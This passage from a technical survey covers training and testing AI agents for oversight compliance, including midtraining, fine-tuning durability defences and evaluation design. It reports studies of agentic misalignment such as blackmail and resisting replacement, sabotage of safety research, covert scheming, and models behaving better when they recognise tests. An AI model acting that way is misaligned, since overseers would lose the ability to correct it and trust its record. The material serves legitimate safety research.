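The documents, combined with better chat data, also improved every measure in a separate audit, a lightweight version of the automated assessment. The improvement lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round used harmlessness tasks, which encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

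The model did not fully adopt the content of its training data. Its answers differed depending on whether a question was about what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same difference.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler experiment to show how documents can change what a model learns from later examples. The experiment adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave and why.

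In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that expressed those preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

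As in the earlier example of the genuine stop order and the monitoring notice, the fine-tuning data fit both explanations equally well. Midtraining influences which one the model learns by making that explanation more familiar before fine-tuning. A developer could use midtraining even when no available training domain distinguishes the two explanations, but would have to know which one to teach.

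Li and colleagues then applied midtraining to agentic misalignment, using a specification that explains why a model should accept its own replacement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, while the test put the model in charge of a company's e-mail. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without midtraining, left rates of 48% and 14%, respectively.

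Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. That figure excludes the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents, so it does not show that midtraining is better for a fixed total amount of data. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, but both versions' results were then so close to zero that any difference would be hard to detect.

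The content of the specification mattered too. Li and colleagues compared a specification containing only five rules with two longer versions, one that added reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misalignment and made the model less likely to reinterpret its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more detailed rules.

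### How little contrary evidence can undo it

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less encouraged, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment comes from a statement of research priorities, so it carries less weight than an experiment. But it appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and the same post mentions that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

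Experiments from outside the company give a more precise reason for caution. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, one model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents.

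So far, this matches the cheese experiment. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured profit over the charter, the first figure fell from 90% to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter.

The model has good reason to change its behaviour, because the ambiguous examples fit both motives and the 164 new ones fit only profit, so only profit explains all the fine-tuning data. The documents did strikingly little to prevent the change. Graders who reward violations in even a small share of an agent's training cases may supply the same kind of evidence. Scattered grading errors would probably do less damage than 164 examples that all point to one simple alternative, but errors that consistently favour finishing the task over staying within bounds would closely resemble those examples.

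Talking to the model did not reveal the change. The versions trained with and without the contrary examples showed about equal knowledge of the charter, and the answers from both favoured following rules over making a profit.

Rules that appeared in the training documents but not in the fine-tuning examples also generalised weakly. Baines and colleagues left two of the seven rules out of fine-tuning and used only examples that favoured the charter. The documents raised compliance with the two missing rules from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those rules without showing anyone following them.

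These results are less favourable than Anthropic's, perhaps because the charter is fictional. A model pretrained on text about blackmail can infer that a decent assistant would refuse to commit blackmail, but an invented shipping rule cannot be inferred from five other rules. Baines and colleagues used invented rules to exclude such prior knowledge, and acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

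### Which weights learn the behaviour

Limiting which parts of the network change during training can also influence how far a behaviour spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied this with two unwanted traits, giving unsafe advice and agreeing excessively with the user. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others, such as home repairs.

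For each pair of subjects, the two rates lay close to a straight line on the probit scale introduced for image classifiers in the section on model selection. Roughly the same line fitted all five models, across different learning rates and amounts of training. A line fitted to four models usually predicted the fifth, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. There were exceptions, especially for unsafe advice.

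Common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues tried weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and low-rank updates, which limit the form weight changes can take. On Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slope for any pair of subjects by more than 0.13. These methods reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

Updating only the last three layers had a larger effect. On the same model, it lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28 compared with updating every layer. Updating only the first three layers generally gave steeper slopes.

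For example, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 after early-layer training and 0.37 after late-layer training. If both lines had an intercept of −0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 62% of the time after early-layer training and 49% after late-layer training. At a medical rate of 50%, the repair rate would be the same for both.

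The measured rates follow a similar pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired early-layer and late-layer models whose rates on the training subject differed by at most two points. The median difference on other subjects was about 2 points in favour of late layers, but it was 28 points among pairs where both models showed the trait at least half the time. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers learned it.

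A developer who trains oversight compliance wants the behaviour to spread, so they might do the reverse and let the early layers learn it. A little evidence from outside the two traits supports this. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, early-layer updates again gave steeper slopes than late-layer ones on other kinds of text and in other languages. But the researchers did not train any model to be safer, and a steeper slope does not by itself guarantee a higher rate in the new setting.

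The line also shows why a high score in training may not be enough. Suppose compliance followed a line with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0. A model that complied 99.9% of the time in its training domains would comply only 97.4% in the new one. Its violation rate would rise 26-fold, from 0.1% to 2.6%.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test any domain generalisation objective. Weight decay and low-rank updates did not change the slope, but neither uses information about domains, so this result is little evidence about whether invariant risk minimisation or gradient alignment could change it.

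### When a good behaviour spreads too far

Trained behaviour can generalise too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on answers that were right in their own context and found that the models repeated the behaviour where it was wrong. For instance, selecting animals by sex is normal in livestock breeding. After training on 1,000 examples of such breeding advice, the models gave misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people 29.2–51.1% of the time, up from 0.6–3.4%.

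Training on a second set of examples, which recommended keeping and sharing research data, raised the share of misaligned answers about people's private data from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Training on a third set, about physical danger, produced smaller increases in the two Llama models, which already did badly before this training.

The training data contained no harmful examples, so filtering for them would not have helped. General safety tests would have missed most of the damage, since scores on three broad benchmarks hardly changed. Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, which makes the confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

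They trace the problem to how the models represent the questions. A question about breeding cattle and one about hiring people can have similar representations, so an update that changes the answer to one also changes the answer to the other. The gradient methods described earlier do not prevent this unless one of the training domains includes cases where the behaviour should not apply.

Examples of that limit work very well. Adding 50 examples of good answers about private data brought the privacy problem back to its level before training, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. However, it is difficult to know which context needs such targeted examples.

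An agent's permissions create the same risk. Deleting old files without asking may be right in a disposable test environment but a serious violation on a customer's server. If the training data contain only the first case, the agent may learn that deleting files without asking is fine. As with the earlier e-mail example, the data should include cases with and without permission, and state which applies in each.

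### Better data or a better objective

These experiments show that better data and a domain generalisation objective can each make a large difference when the other stays the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, better responses to similar scenarios reduced misalignment from 15% to 3% under ordinary fine-tuning. With the data held fixed, AIR, the one-sided consistency penalty from the previous section, made a model far more consistent on unseen safety prompts. None of the experiments compares the two approaches using equal amounts of data and computing power, and their tests and models differ too much to say which gain is larger.

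A data set that works well with one training method may do much less with another. Baines and colleagues tested their charter documents with two training methods on a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model. With reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, the gain was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. However, the control was trained on fewer tokens, and reinforcement learning is not a domain generalisation objective.

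For oversight compliance, it is better to start by improving the data than by changing the training objective. Better data have improved results in agentic tests where the model faces shutdown or replacement, whereas AIR was tested only on text prompts. A new objective also relies on evidence in the data, as the example of the monitoring notice showed. But better data do not make such an objective unnecessary, because ordinary fine-tuning minimises average loss and can therefore neglect a rare deployment in which the model often violates its limits.

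A direct comparison would train four versions of one model with equal tokens and computing power. Two would train on plain demonstrations of compliance and two on demonstrations that include reasons. Within each pair, one would use an ordinary objective and the other would use AIR or a penalty on the worst domain. Comparing the violation rates in the worst held-out agentic deployment would show how much the data and the objective each contribute, and whether changing the objective still helps once the demonstrations include reasons.

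## Keeping the behaviour through later fine-tuning

A model that complies with oversight in every held-out deployment may still stop complying after further training changes its weights from θ to θ′. The experiments below measure refusals of harmful requests or the removal of hazardous knowledge, not oversight compliance.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 update steps on 100 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no harmful requests or refusals among them. The share of harmful requests in a benchmark that the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples first lowered the rate to 0%, but the same kind of fine-tuning then raised it to 59.6%.

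This fine-tuning was harsh enough to also lower the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. With low-rank updates, the model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but with 44.8% after 5,000, so these updates mainly delayed the damage.

The obvious explanation is that the new task's gradient conflicts with that of the behaviour. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss, b the gradient of the loss on the behaviour to be kept, and H the matrix of second derivatives of that second loss. A training step of size α on the new task changes the behaviour's loss by approximately

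−α(g · b) + ½α² · gᵀHg.

The first term is the damage from conflict. To test how much it matters, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. A second method of picking low-conflict examples gave 66.7%. Avoiding conflict therefore reduces the damage but leaves most of it in place.

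The second term suggests one reason. If safety training has fitted the behaviour well, b is close to zero, so there is almost no conflict to measure for any new task. The loss can still rise because of its curvature.

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. Two results support this. Starting each response with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful responses from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with extra safety training, and training on only 10 safety examples brought it back to 0%. The 11.2-fold rise in curvature for refusals in the last layer is weaker evidence, because they estimated curvature from the gradients of refusals, which grow anyway once a model stops refusing.

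A repair this small suggests that developers should repeat some safety training after every fine-tuning. This may not work for oversight, because most refusals open in much the same way, whereas an honest report on a long session has no standard opening that ten examples could restore.

### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) distinguishes users who weaken a safeguard by accident from adversaries who try to remove it. The available protections depend on who runs the later training. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers controls the procedure, so it can correct updates, replay old examples and test the result. Once the weights are public, anyone who wants to remove the behaviour can skip these precautions, so any protection has to be in the weights already.

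The right measure differs too: an average over typical fine-tuning jobs for accidental loss, and the worst case for deliberate removal.

### Simulating the later fine-tuning

Meta-learning can protect the behaviour by adjusting the weights before fine-tuning. The trial step, which uses some of the training domains in MLDG, here imitates the later fine-tuning, and the outer step adjusts the original weights so that the behaviour remains after the trial step. If the fine-tuning is one short, harmless step, this rewards a positive inner product g · b between the gradients for the new task and the behaviour, as MLDG does between domains.

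Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used this structure to protect safeguards against deliberate removal. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard. In each iteration, an inner loop simulates an adversary by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps. The outer loop computes a safety loss on the altered copy and uses its gradient to update the original weights, along with a second loss that preserves general ability. This is first-order MAML with the opposite aim, which is to find weights from which the adversary's fine-tuning fails.

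When the outer loss rewarded a high loss for the adversary, the model learned to disrupt the first few inner steps, after which the adversary recovered. An outer loss that rewarded uncertain predictions eventually led the model to block the adversary throughout the simulated run.

One experiment removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, where guessing would give 25%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. With RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, accuracy rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9% under the same attacks. However, TAR also substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

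TAR protected refusals much less well. After tampering, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 before tampering. This result is the more relevant one because oversight compliance is more like refusing than like lacking knowledge.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single harmful step. If f is the loss on safe responses and h is the loss on harmful ones, Booster minimises

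f(θ) + λ · [h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h/‖∇h‖)].

The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would help an adversary. For a small step it is approximately α‖∇h‖, so the penalty favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Booster avoids second derivatives and needs three gradient computations per update. It reduced average harmfulness scores by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and by up to 20.08% compared with RepNoise. Vaccine makes a model's internal representations less sensitive to disturbance, while RepNoise pushes its representations of harmful text towards noise.

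Huang and colleagues designed Booster on the assumption that harmful data cause the damage to safety, partly because fine-tuning on film-review sentiment hardly affected safety in one experiment. But in a later study, described below, sentiment was by far the mildest of three harmless tasks, and the other two, mathematics and code, did serious damage. Booster's simulated harmful step may therefore miss much of the safety loss caused by fine-tuning on harmless data.

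Qi and colleagues later re-examined TAR and RepNoise and found that small changes to the evaluation, even a different random seed, could make either fail. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that defences which prepare a model before harmful fine-tuning are fragile. Qi and colleagues do not rule out better versions, and such defences may still require more effort from an adversary.

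### Invariance without a simulation

The cost of simulating an adversary led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, to try the penalty from invariant risk minimisation instead. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Their method, ILU, minimises

L_unlearn(θ) + λ · (∂L_D(w·θ)/∂w at w = 1)²,

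where D is an unrelated fine-tuning data set, usually school mathematics, and w rescales the model's outputs.

"Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning" removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta and then fine-tuned the model on six unrelated tasks. The original model got 36% of the biosecurity questions wrong, and guessing would get 75% wrong. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) raised the error rate to 68%, but the rate averaged only 42% during the later fine-tuning. With the penalty from invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) added to RMU, the average was 65%, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as with RMU alone.

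On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU and TAR both averaged 70%, but ILU took 118 minutes to train and TAR took 7,442. ILU's gain was smaller than on Zephyr because the unlearning method it builds on already averaged 61% without protection.

It is unclear why the penalty works. Invariant risk minimisation learns from differences between domains, which a single data set lacks. With one data set, the penalty applies only when rescaling the model's outputs would improve its performance on mathematics. Using three data sets worked slightly less well than using one. Wang and colleagues did find a difference in how the weights moved, though it does not explain what produced the protection. After ordinary unlearning, later fine-tuning partly reversed the original weight change (a cosine of −0.41 between the two changes). With ILU, the two changes were nearly perpendicular (0.09).

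ILU helped less against deliberate relearning, which lowered the error rate to 54% with ILU and to 36% with RMU alone. A method that looks for flat regions of the loss kept it at 60%. However, Qi and colleagues found that scores on this set of questions sometimes don't reflect whether a model has lost the knowledge.

### Correcting an update when it conflicts

A developer who controls the later training can protect the behaviour during it. Continual learning, the study of how to train on tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones, supplies the standard tools. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), from 2017, stores examples of each earlier task and changes any update that would raise the loss on one of them. A-GEM, a cheaper version from 2018, uses the average gradient b over all the stored examples. If g · b is negative, it replaces g with

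g′ = g − [(g · b)/‖b‖²] · b.

Suppose the task gradient is g = (1, 0) and the reference gradient is b = (−1, 1). Their product is −1, so a step of size α on the new task would raise the loss on the stored examples by about α. Since ‖b‖² = 2, the corrected gradient is

g′ = (1, 0) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

The dot product of g′ and b is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so to first order the step no longer harms the stored behaviour. Progress on the new task is half as fast, because g · g′ is 0.5, whereas g · g is 1.

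Averaging the gradients of stored examples can hide a conflict between the new task and one of the stored behaviours. Suppose the examples cover stop orders, with gradient (−1, 1), and honest reporting, with gradient (3, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which agrees with the task gradient, so A-GEM makes no correction and the model gets worse at stopping. GEM checks each behaviour separately and would again use (0.5, 0.5). This is a reason to keep the different parts of oversight compliance separate in memory.

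The correction also does nothing when b is zero, and b is close to zero just after successful safety training. A-GEM therefore starts to act only once the behaviour has begun to degrade, and it then prevents further degradation without restoring what was lost.

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) weights the task and safety gradients instead of projecting one of them. The model generates several responses to each training prompt, and another language model scores their safety. The safety gradient gets more weight when the scores are low or variable. If the responses are consistently unsafe, the model trains on a refusal. The two objectives conflict most when the customer's data contain harmful answers, because the task objective then rewards answers that the safety objective penalises.

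### Stored examples in practice

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several continual-learning methods on language models. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment or code. In a second condition, 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

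| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Lisa | – | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

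EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety, without storing any examples. DER stores examples with the safe model's original output scores and penalises drift from those scores. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the new data, which makes it a form of pooled training. Lisa alternates between training on the safety data and training on the new task.

A-GEM almost eliminated the accidental loss. It lowered accuracy in mathematics by about two points and didn't lower it on the main code test. With harmful data, it did clearly worse than simple mixing on two of the three tasks. DER, SafeInstr and Lisa all train towards safe responses, so they can undo damage that A-GEM would only have stopped from growing. Alssum and colleagues did not report simple mixing for harmless data, so we can't tell from their results whether A-GEM's projection has any advantage there. That comparison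 would be useful because pooled training was so hard to beat on image benchmarks.

Replay has the side effect of making the model refuse more harmless requests. After fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. The model trained with LwF, which keeps internal representations of the new data close to the safe model's, refused only 3.0% of them, and harmful requests succeeded 2.7% of the time. But when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%, harmful requests succeeded 55.6% of the time with LwF, compared with 3.5% with DER.

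### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Models are often adapted more than once, and the losses add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples each, and later added finance and science. The model started with a safety score of 91.4, which averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | After medicine | After law | After code | After all five |
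|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain low-rank fine-tuning | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with a safety gradient, much as A-GEM does. It was only slightly better than mixing. SafeAnchor computes a separate gradient for each of 500 safety examples and finds the directions in which these gradients are largest. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the gradients' variance. SafeAnchor then removes most of each update's component along those directions, even when the update doesn't conflict with the safety gradients.

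This avoids the problem of a zero average. If two safety examples have gradients (−1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is zero, so A-GEM leaves the task gradient unchanged. But both gradients lie along the same line, and removing the component of the task gradient (1, 0) along that line gives (0.5, 0.5), the same corrected gradient as before.

SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples, and retrains briefly if a safety check fails. Projection accounted for most of the benefit, since the safety score after three domains was still 82.4 without these two additions. Recomputing the protected directions after each domain also helped, as leaving them fixed gave a score of 80.1. SafeAnchor scored 61.4 on the three new domains, compared with 62.7 for plain fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 without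 protection.

The lead over the other methods is large, but both models are small and the score mixes three different properties. The safety check also takes its prompts from the same benchmark as the refusal part of the score. Eight directions per layer may not be enough to capture an agent's compliance with oversight, which includes stopping, asking for permission and reporting honestly. The method also doesn't protect against someone deliberately removing the behaviour, because it works only if the person doing the training uses it.

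### Why resistance to weight changes is a separate property

Suppose an agent stops when a score is positive. In one model the score is 10c − 5, where c is 1 if a monitoring notice is present and 0 otherwise. Changing the 10 or the 5 by up to 1 alters none of its decisions, so the model is very resistant to later training. But it ignores a genuine stop order that comes without a notice. A second model uses 0.1v − 0.05, where v is 1 if the stop order is genuine and 0 otherwise. This model makes the right decision in every deployment, but lowering the constant by 0.06 makes it ignore every stop order.

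Experiments on refusals also show that robustness to prompts and robustness to fine-tuning are separate. Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with other methods, two of which were designed to withstand hostile prompts. Both did so before tampering, but afterwards attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 78.3% and 84.8% of the time, no better than with ordinary refusal training. TAR's training varies the weights but not the prompts, so it gives no particular reason to expect stability in a new setting. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test for open models, because users can change a model's behaviour through its prompts or internal representations without changing the weights.

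The two properties can still occur together. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of harmful requests with automatically generated hostile text attached, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for plain fine-tuning. SafeAnchor did not train against such text, so it probably preserved resistance the original model already had. If the original model had relied on a monitoring notice, the same method would have preserved that reliance too.

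A developer needs to measure the violation rate v_d(θ′) with the final weights θ′, in deployments that neither round of training covered. This rate could be high even if v_d(θ) was low in those deployments before fine-tuning and v_d(θ′) is low in familiar ones, because fine-tuning may increase violations only in deployments that nobody has tested.

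## Testing whether oversight compliance holds

A test of oversight compliance must measure how often the finished model breaks its limits in kinds of deployment that its training didn't cover. The procedure below lists the acts that count as violations, groups scenarios into families, holds out whole families from training, compares the result with pooled training, reports the worst family, and checks that the model hasn't merely become passive. Most of these steps are straightforward. The harder problem is that a model may recognise the test, which makes a good result difficult to interpret, as studies from 2025 and 2026 show.

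### From observable acts to held-out families

Before running any model, the tester has to write down what in the log would count as a violation in each scenario, because it is easy to excuse an act after seeing it. It also helps to record how far a model went. In a test of cybersecurity agents described below, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used five stages, from investigating an outside party to trying to send it malicious code. The first two stages had no effect outside the permitted scope, so a model that only looked at a forbidden route scored differently from one that took it.

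Graders should compare the model's actions with the log and give no credit for its explanation. In one of Anthropic's security incidents, the company's offline monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable.

The second step is to group the scenarios into families that share a task, tools, stakes, length and apparent level of supervision. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did something similar when they tested whether coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. A set of families for oversight compliance might look like this:

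| Family | Violation in the log | Matched case where the right answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight server maintenance, nobody apparently watching | uses an account outside the granted scope | the scope includes that account |
| Short customer chat with a payment tool | pays without approval | approval is on record |
| Coding session with a stop order near the end | keeps working after a genuine order | the words appear only in a file the agent reads |
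| Long research task with a failed experiment | leaves the failure out of its report | the experiment succeeded |
| Work on a training pipeline | changes its own training without permission | the person responsible asked for the change |

The third step is to keep some whole families out of training, and to choose the checkpoint on different families from those in the final test.

### The comparison with pooled training

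To tell whether a special training objective caused a low violation rate in a held-out family, the tester needs to compare three models: the model before compliance training, one trained with the new objective, and one given pooled training on the same data with equal computing power and tuning. The original model might already have behaved well in that family, or pooled training might have worked just as well as the new objective.

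Tests of AI misconduct have often lacked such controls. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI report that criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. The article also points out that the researchers behind the well-known blackmail test set out to make the model commit blackmail and closed off its other options. Such a test can show what a model is capable of, but the rate of misconduct it produces means little without the rate from a version that leaves the other options open.

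Small differences between methods take many runs to detect. Suppose pooled training has a violation rate of 2% and the new objective 1%. An ordinary significance test needs about 2,300 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 5%, about 430 runs of each are enough.

Running both models on the same scenarios makes the comparison more efficient, because only the scenarios where their results differ matter. If the pooled-training model fails 12 of 300 scenarios that the new-objective model passes, and the reverse happens on 3, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if the two models were equally likely to fail. To compare the methods rather than two particular models, the developer has to train several models with each, because results on image benchmarks varied considerably between repeats of the same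 training.

### How much a clean result can show

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

With one violation in 300 trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.6%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs roughly 30,000 trials without a violation. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 violations in a million sessions.

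The 1% bound applies only to the family the trials came from. Suppose the tester runs 300 trials in each of ten families and finds no violations. Pooling all 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.1% on the average rate across families, but one family could still have a rate of nearly 1%. The 1% bound also holds for the worst family, provided the tester reports all ten. If every family had a true rate of 1%, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one showed no violations, so a report on only the most favourable family is weak evidence.

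The calculation also assumes independent trials, and repeats of one scenario are not independent evidence about the family. If a tester runs 100 scenarios three times each and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are effectively only 100 trials, and the bound rises to 3%. The bound also rises if graders miss violations. If they catch only half, 300 independent trials with no detected violations give a bound of 2%.

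Long sessions need their own trials because they contain more opportunities to go wrong. An agent with a 0.1% chance of exceeding its permissions at each of 200 decisions will exceed them at least once in about 18% of sessions, if the chances are independent. The same agent would score 99.9% for compliance on a test of single decisions.

The tester should also report group-level accuracy. If the model complies 95% of the time in each of five independent settings, it complies in all five in

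0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of cases. For a group-level accuracy of 95% with independent failures, the model would have to comply about 99% of the time in each setting. The gap between average and group-level accuracy can be much larger in practice, as the earlier results for commercial models on disguised harmful requests showed.

### Checking for passivity

A model can avoid every violation by doing nothing. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. A refusal doesn't harm the research, but it gives little evidence about how the model would behave while doing the work.

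The table above matches each scenario in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which the same act is right, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always stops scores zero, as does one that never stops. An agent that holds back in 98% of the forbidden cases but acts in only 60% of the permitted ones gets between 58% and 60% of the pairs right.

A model may also commit no violations because it was unable to. The tester should find out why and, if an obstacle prevented a violation, repeat the scenario without it. An agent that stops after doing damage has not fully complied. In AISI's reruns of the incident described below, models that stopped usually did not undo their earlier actions against the target.

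### Why the test itself may be the cue

Recording and grading a session is a form of supervision, so nobody can train or test a model in a real unsupervised deployment. Every training example could therefore contain signs of grading, just as every genuine stop order in the earlier example came with a monitoring notice.

Suppose the model recognises a share a of the test runs as tests. Its measured violation rate is then

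v_test = a · v_aware + (1 − a) · v_unaware,

where v_aware and v_unaware are its rates when it does and does not recognise the test. In real use, a is probably much lower, so the rate there will be closer to v_unaware. If the model recognises 80% of the tests, never misbehaves in those and has a violation rate of 5% in the rest, the test will show 1%.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model recognises some runs as tests. If a model commits no violations in 300 runs but recognises 270 of them as tests, only 30 runs give evidence about v_unaware. The 95% upper bound for that rate is then 9.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs had gone unrecognised.

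Evaluators can run every scenario in two versions, one with apparent supervision and one without. If the model commits 3 violations in 300 supervised runs and 18 in the matching unsupervised runs, its compliance clearly depends on apparent supervision. Equal rates are harder to interpret because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

Models find it harder to tell a test from real deployment when the test is more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a simulated workplace for their coding agents, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its records from those of real deployments. Realistic simulation is probably the best available approach, but it has to be repeated for each new model because a better model may notice something that earlier ones missed.

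### The 2025 anti-scheming training

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, from written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They measured how this training affected the models' behaviour on unfamiliar tests and what part the models' awareness of being tested played.

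They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These rates are averages, so the rate in a single evaluation could be much higher. If all of o3's remaining covert actions had occurred in one of the 26 evaluations, its rate there would have been about 10%.

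The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the evaluations as tests of alignment. The models took covert actions less often when the researchers increased this awareness and more often when the researchers reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

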